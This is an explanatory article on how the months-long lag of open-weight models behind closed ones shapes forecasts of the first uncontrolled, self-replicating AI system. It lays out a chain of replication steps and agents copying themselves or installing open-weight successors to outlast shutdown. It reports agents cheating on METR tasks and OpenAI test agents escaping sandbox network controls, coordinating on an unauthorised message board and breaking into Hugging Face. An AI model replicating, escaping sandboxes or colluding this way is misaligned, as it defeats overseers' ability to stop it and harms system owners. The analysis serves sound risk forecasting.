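# How the lag of open-weight models affects forecasts of autonomous replication by AI

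## What are open-weight models and autonomous replication?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. An AI system replicates autonomously when it sets up working copies of itself on other computers without human help and keeps them running. People who forecast when an AI system will first replicate autonomously outside anyone's control often start with the best closed models, whose weights only their developers hold, and then add the time open-weight models need to catch up.

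### What it takes to run a model

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, which then largely determine what the model produces. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, has studied open models. Its *Glossary* similarly defines weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output in response to its inputs.

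Running the model requires processors with enough memory to hold the file. In practice, these are graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. For *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, an AI safety research group, used several open-weight models from the Qwen family. The weights of the largest, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, take up about 119 gigabytes. The researchers ran it on two H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. They ran a smaller Qwen model, Qwen3.6-27B, on a single A100 GPU, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

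The last two components are serving software and a harness. Serving software loads the weights into the processors' memory, accepts requests and returns the model's output. A harness, which many researchers call scaffolding, is the software around the model that lets it run commands, use tools and keep notes. Without one, a model can only produce text, such as instructions for copying a file. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple harness. It sends the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model writes its next action as text, and the harness carries out that action on a computer and adds the result to the text the model receives at the next step. This repeats until the model declares the task finished or gets stuck.

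A full working copy of an AI system consists of weights, serving software and a harness, on a machine large enough to run them. Outsiders cannot get the weights of a closed model, but they can download those of an open-weight model for free, which leaves the machine as the scarce part. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but anyone who has the weights pays only for computing time.

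### Open-weight and closed models

The practical difference between the two kinds of model lies in who can run them, change them, watch their use and withdraw them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scale of access to AI models. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Further along, people can use it through an application or an API, which lets other programs send requests to the developer's service. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through an API, which means training it further on their own examples, without giving them the weights. All of these count as closed models. A model is open-weight if outsiders can download its weights.

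Most open-weight models are not "open source" in the stricter sense, because their developers withhold the training code and data. Some, such as Meta's Llama models, also have licences that restrict their use. Neither limit matters much for replication, because a copy can run without the training code or data, and a licence imposes legal duties but does not technically prevent the model from running.

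Anyone who holds the weights can also change the model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a user with the weights can often train the model to stop refusing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities. According to its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that releases the weights can also no longer monitor all use, ban a user, improve the safeguards on every copy or withdraw the model. The developer of a closed model can still do all of these things because every request passes through its service.

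A company also cannot close a model once it has released the weights, though it can release a closed model at any time, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model from their pages, which deters casual users but doesn't remove the copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere.

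These statements are only about the developer, and others may still be able to interfere. NTIA notes in its discussion of take-down requests that large models are more likely than small ones to run in commercial data centres. The owner of a data centre can disconnect a customer. Tse and colleagues add that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing and expertise. An open-weight model that fits on one processor is therefore harder to police than one that needs many.

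Someone who steals the weights of a closed model can run and alter it much as if it were open, so forecasts of autonomous replication have to account for weight theft as well as open release.

### Autonomous replication as a chain of steps

Some researchers define autonomous replication more broadly than others. Kinniment and colleagues at METR, which evaluates what AI models can do on their own, wrote of "autonomous replication and adaptation". They consider a system capable of this to the extent that it can make money, use money or other resources to get more computing, install its weights and harness on new machines and improve itself, and notice when a plan has failed and try another. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a similar list but adds maintaining the copies once they are installed. Bengio and colleagues use a looser definition that includes variants of a system as well as exact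 copies.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), a group at Fudan University in Shanghai, define replication much more narrowly in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. Under their definition, a system replicates when it creates a running, separate copy of itself, with the same functions, on a device it can access. The definition does not involve money or survival.

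It helps to lay the whole thing out as a chain:

1. **Get computing.** The system rents machines with money that it has earned or otherwise obtained, or it takes over machines that belong to someone else.
2. **Put the weights and the harness on them.** The machines need enough storage for the file and enough processor memory to run it.
3. **Start the copy.** The serving software has to load the weights, and the harness has to connect to it, so that the copy can act and not merely sit on a disk.
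4. **Keep the machines.** Rented computing brings a bill every month, and the owner of a hijacked machine may notice what it is doing.
5. **Survive attempts at removal** by owners, hosting companies, security firms or the police.
6. **Repeat**, with the copy now doing the work.

The Fudan definition covers the middle of this chain, from access to a machine to a running copy. METR's definition covers more of the chain and requires the model to obtain money and adapt its plans, which affects whether a copy could last.

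Kinniment and colleagues at METR deliberately do not require that a system be able to escape by stealing its own weights from its developer. They wanted a threshold that would still be useful after a leak or theft, when the system might already have access to its weights. The same reasoning applies to open-weight models, because a system built on one does not need to steal weights that are already public.

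Pan and colleagues insist on the word "separate" for a related reason. If a system that runs on a closed model copies its harness to a new computer, the new harness still sends every request to the developer's servers. Both the original and the copy stop when the developer switches off the service. Pan and colleagues mainly tested models with downloadable weights because only those could produce an independent copy.

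### A copy in a test and a system that nobody controls

Models have completed the copying part of the chain in prepared tests, but those tests cover much less than forecasters have in mind. Pan and colleagues counted a trial as a success when the copied model and its harness were running on the target device and responded to queries. Air and colleagues likewise counted a copy once it answered requests, and they treated its ability to make a further copy as a separate, stricter test. Their experiments gave the system a known target, on a machine with suitable processors and without the defences a real company would have. Neither group required a copy to earn money to pay for the computer it ran on.

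An uncontrolled self-running system is an AI system that buys or takes its own computing, copies itself, and cannot be switched off by any person or company. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because somebody can unplug the machine that any single copy runs on. A system gets beyond control when its copies spread across many machines with different owners, so that anyone who wants to stop it has to find and disable all of them. Even a system that can copy itself will die out if each copy leaves, on average, fewer than one working successor before somebody removes it, and a test that ends with one responsive copy does not measure that average.

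### Ability, inclination and deliberate launch

A model's capability to replicate is distinct from its propensity to try without being asked. Air and colleagues draw this distinction explicitly and measure only capability, since they instructed the models to replicate. Kinniment and colleagues went further. When a model refused a task, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence announcing a plan and let the model continue. This is a sensible way to test what a model can do, but the resulting success rate does not show how often the model would attempt replication unprompted. On propensity, Air and colleagues cite AISI, which had reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations up to 2025.

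Besides capability and propensity, Bengio and colleagues name a third condition, the environment in which people deploy a system. A customer-service chatbot has fewer opportunities to replicate than an agent with access to cloud computing, even if both use the same model.

A model's propensity to replicate matters much less once a person launches it on purpose. That person might be malicious, but Bengio and colleagues also mention people who believe that reducing human control over AI would be good, and people so attached to AI systems that they want to free them of restrictions. The launcher supplies the goal in the first instruction and, with an open-weight model, can train out refusals beforehand. The replication is still autonomous if nobody helps with the later steps. It is uncontrolled only if the launcher, too, has lost or given up the means to stop it; a criminal who can shut down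 every copy is operating malicious software. A forecast should state whether a deliberate launch counts, because a willing person launching a capable model is a different event from a model replicating unprompted.

Some specialists doubt that open release adds to the danger of losing control of AI. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the risks in their framework because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models and so has a stake in the answer. Their claim is only about the current evidence, and they undertake to add the risk if later evidence supports it. They also accept that a developer cannot see what happens to published weights or recall them, and the forecasts of autonomous replication start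 from those facts.

### The lag and the date

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. For example, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on a set of short cybersecurity tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic released in February 2026. The lag on those tasks was therefore four months. In 2024 the NTIA recommended that the US government assess the "lag time" between a capability appearing in leading closed models and appearing in open ones, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

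Forecasters use the lag to help estimate when the first uncontrolled, self-running AI system will appear anywhere in the world. Any such system counts, whatever model it runs on and whoever started it, but a demonstration that researchers can end does not. The event can't happen before some model is capable of it, but it may happen later. If closed models reached the necessary level in January and the lag were four months, an open-weight model would reach it in May. Anyone with suitable machines could then try to start such a system, so the event would come in May at the earliest, unless a closed model had already escaped human control.

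## Why do forecasts of autonomous replication follow open-weight models?

An AI system could end up running outside anyone's control in four ways. Someone could steal a closed model's weights, or the model could copy them out itself. An agent, meaning a model that acts through a harness, could copy only its instructions and memory and keep using a company's model over the internet. A system could run on an open-weight model from the start. Or an agent that runs on a closed model could install an open-weight model to carry on in its place. Forecasts tend to follow open-weight models because the last two ways need a capable one, nobody can predict when a theft will happen, and a company can cut off an agent that depends on its service.

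### Stealing a closed model's weights

*Personality Self-Replicators*, a blog post from early 2026, estimates that the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) take up about one terabyte. Uploading that much would take nine days over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second, but little more than two hours over a connection a hundred times faster. File size therefore delays a theft but doesn't prevent it, and may matter mainly because the developer could notice such a large, unusual transfer. Anyone who obtains the file also needs at least 13 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold it, whereas Air and colleagues needed two for their largest Qwen model.

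Developers also guard against theft. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, requires stricter security for a model that reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

The thief's motives matter too, because most thieves would want to keep control of what they stole. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee briefly describes what a government might do with an unreleased model. It might use the model to speed up its own AI research, train it to stop refusing requests and use it for surveillance or weapons development, or sell the weights to another country, perhaps for more than $100 million. None of these uses requires releasing the model. Banerjee doubts that a government would publish stolen weights, since exposure would harm its diplomatic relations and the developer could recognise its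 own model, for example by having trained it to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase. Activists might publish stolen weights because they believe in open source, but Banerjee thinks this very unlikely.

In the remaining case, a model copies its own weights to computers its developer does not monitor. This would directly create an uncontrolled system, but the model would have to get past its developer's security and then find and keep enough hardware to run on.

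A closed model might also start running without permission on its developer's own computers, which researchers call a rogue deployment. METR has studied how close current models are to doing this and found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. A rogue deployment would have frontier abilities from its first day, but the developer could switch off the computers once it found out.

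The risk that someone steals a frontier model's weights also depends on the lag. Banerjee points out that stolen weights are worth less if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. A longer lag gives thieves more reason and more time to steal them. If a theft did succeed, the lag would no longer matter to the forecast, because the replicating system would run on a frontier model. Forecasters can only estimate the probability of such a theft, but they can see when a developer publishes an open-weight model and can test what it does.

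### Copying the agent but not the model

An agent can spread without moving any weights. OpenClaw, an open-source harness popular since early 2026, turns a language model into a long-running assistant. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, describe each agent's personality and instructions and distinguish it from other OpenClaw agents. *Personality Self-Replicators* uses that term for agents that copy these files to another server and start a second agent there.

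In the post's harmless example, a user tells her agent to copy itself and goes to sleep. The agent uses her cloud account to create a server, installs OpenClaw on it, copies the files across and starts the new agent. The author considers every technical step well within the ability of current models. The server can be small or even free, because the company that runs the model does the heavy computing. Over time the agent would probably have to raise money. People have already set agents to fund themselves through prediction markets, gig work and new cryptocurrency tokens, and the author reports that many of these attempts fail but some succeed.

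Such an agent would be hard to spot because from outside it looks like any other web application that sends requests to a language model. To stop it, hosting companies could shut down its servers, payment firms could block its accounts, and the company that serves the model could refuse its requests. The agent might respond by moving to more obscure hosting, switching cryptocurrencies, or disguising its requests and using another company's model.

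An agent can't easily switch models while few models are good enough to run it. When the author wrote, only the most sophisticated models could support long-running agents, so the few companies that served them could together cut an agent off. The author expects more models, including open-weight ones, to become good enough, and companies could then no longer reliably stop an agent by refusing service.

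Until then, the company behind the model can stop such an agent, if necessary by withdrawing the model from everyone, so the agent is not a fully uncontrolled self-running system. But the company may not recognise the agent's requests among all the others, and a network of such agents could run scams or send spam for some time before anyone acted. The author expects this problem to arrive before models that copy their own weights, because it takes much less skill. The author compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses.

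### What OpenAI could switch off after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. The case shows how much control a developer keeps over a closed model when its agents do things the developer never intended, and how slowly the developer may use that control.

OpenAI was testing AI models' hacking ability in sandboxes, isolated environments on its own research systems, and had disabled some safeguards for the test. On 8 July agents got around the network controls and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to pass their test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports findings from six days at OpenAI's premises. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used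 a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to a summary by Greenblatt. Most of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

The agents' actions reached far beyond OpenAI's network, but the agents themselves ran in its evaluation environment. OpenAI's technical report describes how they used outside accounts to store files and relay traffic, and how they ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and ended it on its own systems. OpenAI was running the agents, so it could shut them down. After a security alert on 19 July, it stopped the evaluation, and its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July it had shut down all the workloads it knew of that used that family of research models, and had locked the weights. Two days later it stopped all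 training and use of the main model. It found one more saved version on 29 July and shut that down too. OpenAI (2026) added in an update to its first public statement that it had encrypted the model.

OpenAI could have acted much sooner. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to the evaluation but advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this period among several times the company missed or failed to act on warnings. OpenAI shut down the research models nearly four weeks after that alert. The outside investigators did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the break-in went, so the account of how OpenAI contained the break-in rests largely on the company's own report.

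If the same agents had been running on an open-weight model, on machines they had rented or taken over, Hugging Face could still have expelled them from its systems, but nobody could have locked the weights. Each company whose machines they used would have had to find and shut them down separately, and any surviving copy could have started again. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many outside models, including open-source ones, "will soon reach comparable capabilities", but gives no date.

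### Starting from published weights

Someone who wants to launch an autonomously replicating AI can lawfully download an open-weight model, so they don't have to steal the weights or rely on a company to keep providing access. The developer can't enforce refusals, monitor the copies or recall them. Replication then depends on whether the model is capable enough and whether it can get and keep computers. At the rental prices that Air and colleagues give for their largest model, running one copy continuously for a month would cost about $3,600 to $5,800, far more than the small server that an OpenClaw agent needs.

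These obstacles are serious, but many people can try to overcome them. A closed model runs outside its developer's control only if it escapes, somebody steals it, or the developer gives up control, and developers have strong reasons to prevent all three. Once the weights are public, a single person anywhere can try to start an uncontrolled system, and can try again after a failure. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, a 2025 post, argues that this makes the risk far harder to reduce than the risk inside AI companies, and that no workable plan exists for preventing it worldwide. Most research on keeping AI under control assumes that the people running the system want to control it.

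Forecasters add the open-weight lag to the date at which a closed model becomes capable of autonomous replication, mainly because they expect the first serious attempt to come soon after the first capable open-weight release. This assumes that enough people are waiting to try and that at least one of them can get the necessary hardware.

Laws that depend on a developer's control of its models have little effect on autonomous replication by open-weight models. Two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, citing the Hugging Face break-in. The Act would require large developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on government orders, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. A developer following such an order could not stop copies that other people have downloaded.

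### Installing an open-weight model as a successor

An agent that runs on a closed model could also prepare for being cut off by renting or taking over suitable machines, downloading an open-weight model, connecting it to a harness and passing on its instructions and memory. If the company that runs the closed model then refused to serve the original agent, its successor would keep running. *Personality Self-Replicators* comes close to this idea when it notes that agents can switch models, and it predicts that shutdown will be very difficult once an agent uses an open-weight model on hosting that no single company controls.

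A stronger closed model could do the setup and leave an open-weight model to keep the machines, pay for them and eventually copy itself. If keeping a copy running takes less ability than establishing one, a closed agent could start an uncontrolled system before any open-weight model could do so by itself, and a forecast that added the whole lag would give too late a date. The difference is small if the open-weight model constantly loses machines and has to acquire new ones, because it then needs nearly all the skills of the agent that installed it.

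A person could do the same setup by hand, perhaps with a closed model's help, so an agent that installs its own successor changes the forecast mainly if it acts without being asked. The agent's requests would also pass through the developer's service during the setup, giving the developer a chance to notice.

The successor has the same instructions and memory as the original but a different model, so it is not strictly a copy and might behave quite differently. This difference matters to research on whether models preserve themselves, but not to a forecast of the first uncontrolled system, which can run on any model.

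### What developers' safety frameworks cover

A safety framework sets out what a developer will do before it trains, uses or releases a dangerous model. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches a High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. Someone who downloads another company's weights has made no such commitment, and OpenAI cannot make people follow its framework even when they run weights that OpenAI has published.

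A framework can still affect which weights become public. OpenAI tested whether hostile fine-tuning could raise its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, to the High level. METR (2025), which reviewed the method, notes that the experiments covered biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. They did not cover autonomous replication, because OpenAI had by then removed it from the list of capabilities it tracks most closely.

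Under an earlier "beta" version of the framework, OpenAI would deploy only models that, with safeguards in place, scored "medium" or below in every tracked category. One category was Model Autonomy, which included replication, so a high enough score could have blocked a release. In April 2025 OpenAI split this category, continuing to track AI self-improvement but moving "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" to a list of Research Categories, which it studies without setting release thresholds. OpenAI said its threat model, an account of how the capability would lead to severe harm, was not yet mature enough. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under the framework, OpenAI can return replication to the tracked list.

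The change matters less in practice than it might seem, because a model that replicates by taking over other people's computers has to be good at hacking, which OpenAI does track. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) discusses early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might meet the highest cybersecurity threshold, "Critical", and ties this to the need for stronger containment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also lists the inability to direct, modify or shut down a model among the risks the company assesses. OpenAI might therefore hold back a model that could replicate, but give a reason other than replication.

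With this change, forecasters can't expect OpenAI to announce under its framework that a closed model has crossed a replication threshold. They have to judge whether one has from cybersecurity results and separate replication tests, which makes the date from which they count the lag less certain.

### Would an open-weight system come too late to matter?

The main objection to focusing on open-weight models is that they may be too far behind the best closed models of the day to shape events. Daniel Kokotajlo defended a version of this objection in 2025, after he and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human ability.

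*It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models ... Don’t Include Open Source AI*, a second post by the same author as *We Have No Plan*, had criticised the scenario. The story is almost entirely about closed models at one or two leading companies. At the time, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models were about a year behind. On that estimate, the capabilities that frighten the scenario's fictional developers in 2027 would be available to anyone in 2028. The author asked how a rogue AI could be terrifying in one year and not worth mentioning the next, when some of the people running it would take no precautions and others would deliberately give it control.

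Kokotajlo replied in the comments that his team had thought about this a little and that he was not confident. He guessed that a minor developer might release an open-weight model in 2028 that matched the closed model of February 2027, or might decide not to because of the obvious risks. He thought that closed superintelligent systems would by then be working throughout the economy and the military. They would probably detect a terrorist group using the open-weight model to build a biological weapon, and would be able to limit the damage even if they missed it. He added that in the scenario's darker ending, the leading AI would attack rivals that posed a real threat, but that most rivals would not pose one.

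Kokotajlo's argument depends, as he said, on how fast AI improves once it does most of the research. If progress speeds up enormously, a twelve-month lag means a much larger gap in ability than it did before. Another commenter thought that a year would then be long enough to make an open-weight model irrelevant. The critic asked for a survey or a formal argument to support this. Kokotajlo referred to the research published with *AI 2027* and said he would not trust a survey, since hardly anyone had thought seriously about the question. If progress is steadier, an open-weight model a year behind faces defenders who are only somewhat better equipped than they were a year earlier, and Kokotajlo's argument is much weaker. The critic also pointed out that a deliberate slowdown at the leading companies could make open models more dangerous for a time, because the superintelligent defenders would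 arrive later.

Both sides could be right, because they are mostly answering different questions. Kokotajlo's reply is about which systems will decide the course of events. He allows that an open-weight model may match an earlier closed one, and his reply does not rule out such a model being the first to run outside anyone's control. To be first, a system must be able to copy itself and stay ahead of whoever is trying to remove it, but it does not have to compete with the strongest AI in the world. The *Rogue Replication Timeline*, another writer's variation on *AI 2027*, accordingly begins with an open release.

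Ordinary malware can be hard to remove without being powerful. *Personality Self-Replicators* cites the malicious program Emotet. In 2021, law enforcement agencies from eight countries seized servers and made arrests, but Emotet was spreading again within a year. People rebuilt it, so it is only a partial parallel to software that maintains itself. Still, Emotet did real damage without threatening civilisation, and the first uncontrolled AI system might do the same.

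Kokotajlo's argument gives one reason to expect a later date. If strong closed systems search for uncontrolled ones, surviving becomes harder as the best closed models improve. An open-weight model that in 2028 reaches the level that would have been enough in 2027 might then fail, so a forecast that only adds the lag would be too early. How much too early depends on whether the defenders look for small systems that do little visible harm and whether they can act on other people's computers.

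The first uncontrolled system may well not be the most dangerous. A stolen, unreleased model or a rogue deployment inside an AI company would be as capable as the best closed models, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal. *We Have No Plan*, however, rates the global risk from open models as at least as severe as the risk from inside the companies. That rating is easier to defend if open-weight models stay close behind closed ones, but a weak open-weight model could still be the first uncontrolled system even if the lag is long.

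## How far behind closed models are open-weight models?

Estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models roughly three to ten months behind the best closed ones. The range is wide mainly because people test different skills and have different rules for when one model has matched another. On cybersecurity tests, which come closest to measuring the skills an AI system needs to replicate itself, most estimates fall between four and seven months.

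### Lag and score gap

An open-weight model's lag on a test is the time between the date a closed model first scored at least as high and the open-weight model's release. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures this lag on the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis compiles from several difficult benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, 3.4 months after the closed model GPT-5.4 had reached that level.

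The score gap is the difference in points between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on a single date. When yaroslavvb collected the data on 17 June 2026, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had 60 points and the best open-weight model had 51, so the score gap was nine points. On a chart of scores against time, the score gap is the vertical distance between the closed frontier and the open frontier, and the lag is the horizontal distance.

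Converting a gap in benchmark scores into a lag in months requires knowing how fast scores rise. In early 2025, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's o1 with Phi-4, the best downloadable model at the time. o1 was 20 percentage points ahead on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 29 points ahead on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. Those leads are large, but they don't show whether open models would need three months or three years to catch up.

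The time lag and the score gap can also change separately. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 in the data Epoch AI published with its May 2026 estimate. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November 2025, so the lag was five months. The score gap on the day Kimi K2.6 came out was about six points. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the score gap to nearly eight points, while the lag grew by three days.

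For forecasts of autonomous replication, the lag is the measure that matters.

### How a four-month lag fits with an eight-point gap

Epoch's May 2026 estimate covers 1 January to 28 May. Over that period, the best open-weight model trailed the frontier by an average of four months and eight ECI points.

These two figures seem to conflict. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. An earlier Epoch estimate was about 15 points a year. At those rates, a gain of eight points takes 6.4 to 6.9 months. Epoch also compares the eight points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

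Most of the conflict is explained by how Epoch decides that an open model has caught up. ECI scores are quite uncertain. The interval around Kimi K2.6, for instance, runs from 148 to 159, which is wider than the score gap itself. Epoch therefore recalculates the index many times, each time from a new random sample of the benchmark results (bootstrapping). It counts an open model as level with an earlier closed model if the open one scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, so an open model that is probably a little weaker can still pass.

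Epoch also tried a stricter rule that required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, which raised the average lag from four months to six. That is close to the 6.4 to 6.9 months implied by the score gap, and the difference is within the margin of error. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for the score gap is 7 to 11 points, or 6 to over 9 months at 14 points a year.

The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 gives a longer time because the frontier rises in steps. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a score of 150, and no closed model clearly beat it until Gemini 3 Pro in November. If an open-weight model with exactly GPT-5's score had come out on the same day as GPT-5.5, its lag would have been eight and a half months, counted from the first closed model to reach that score. Epoch's procedure instead counts from the most recent day on which the closed frontier was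 no better than the open model. That day would be in mid-November, just before Gemini 3 Pro, so the lag would be only a little over five months.

A forecast that starts when a closed model first reaches the replication threshold should use the stricter figure of six months, because an open-weight model that is probably still weaker than that closed model has probably not reached the threshold. The four-month figure is better for the more cautious question of how soon an open-weight model *might* be as good.

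### Changes since 2024

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that open models were about a year behind closed ones, and the critic of *AI 2027* still used that figure in 2025. Cases from around 2024 support the estimate. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek-V2, an open-weight model released in May 2024, matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4 came out. On WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, open models also took more than a year to reach GPT-4's level, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a 2025 analysis of the scores. Meta's largest Llama 3 model was the first to reach it.

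By October 2025 Epoch's estimate of the average lag had fallen to 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the score gap was seven points. This average covers the whole period since January 2023, during which the lag changed a great deal. DeepSeek-V2's lag was 14 months, but for a short period in 2024 there was no lag because Llama 3.1-405B was about level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That period ended in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini.

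Epoch describes its May 2026 estimate of a four-month lag as slightly higher than its October 2025 estimate of three months, but the lag may not have grown. The earlier estimate averages the lag over score levels across nearly three years, while the later one averages it over days in a five-month period. In 2025, Epoch had too few results to score the newest open-weight models, such as gpt-oss-120b, and warned that the gap probably looked larger than it was.

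The lag in months also depends on how fast the frontier advances, so it can shrink even if open models get no closer in score. Before reasoning models, the ECI frontier rose by 6 points a year, so an open model 8 points behind was 16 months behind. At today's 14 points a year, the same gap is less than seven months.

Sources disagree about whether the lag is still shrinking. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb finds that it peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has since fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months. This calculation includes only the 23 open-weight models, out of 324, that beat every earlier one. It also scores old models on the current version of the index, whose tests are too hard to rank weak models from 2023 reliably. A broader comparison of 17 benchmarks, also from 2026, finds that the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its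 R1 reasoning model, and has grown since.

### Cybersecurity tests

To copy itself, an AI system needs to operate computers over long periods and, in some cases, to hack. General benchmarks include a lot of science and mathematics that it doesn't need for this. There are few direct measurements of the lag on replication tasks, so cybersecurity tests are the nearest substitute.

In its July 2026 study, AISI used 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, and sorted them by the experience a person would need. Of these, 18 require only a technical background, 25 require one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. It also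 matched GPT-5.3-Codex, which is as old as Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One represents a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

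AISI concludes from these two sets of results that open-weight models are four to seven months behind. It had found a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. One result in the new study implies a lag of more than seven months. On the 32-step network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models for hacking even when it came out.

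AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has far fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going. However, the ranges may be the more relevant test for replication because replication is also a chain of steps, and a model that does well on single tasks may still fail partway. Real networks would be harder than these ranges, which have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

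CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2 independently and also found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. CAISI rated the model's overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, which makes the general lag about six months. GLM-5.2 was level with the newer GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis index, so the estimated lag for this one model differs by almost three months depending on the tests used.

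Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the next model in the series, in August 2026. On the Cyber ECI, Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity ability, it matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *Open-weight models*, a page that collects Epoch's research on the subject, dates this result to October 2026 and also lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

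Anthropic's tests suggest a shorter lag for one part of hacking, turning software flaws into working attacks. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was much better at this than earlier models, and AISI had warned that its own results could not predict whether open models would repeat that jump. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write for Anthropic that GLM-5.3 has similarly strong abilities. According to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on a benchmark of flaws in the Chrome browser, and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. The difference is small enough to be chance, and GLM-5.3 was released only about four months after Mythos Preview was announced.

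On a harder internal benchmark, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 tasks, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 solved none. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in how people see open release. The result also covers one narrow skill, whereas Epoch's index covers cybersecurity ability more broadly. An open-weight model can nearly catch up on one step of replication and still be half a year behind on the others, and it can't replicate until it can do every necessary step.

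### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. This measure suits replication well because setting up and maintaining a copy is a long task. Few organisations have published time horizons for open-weight models.

METR tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, and found a 50% time horizon of just under an hour. That was about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model from February 2025, so the lag was more than eight months. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and the result is almost a year old.

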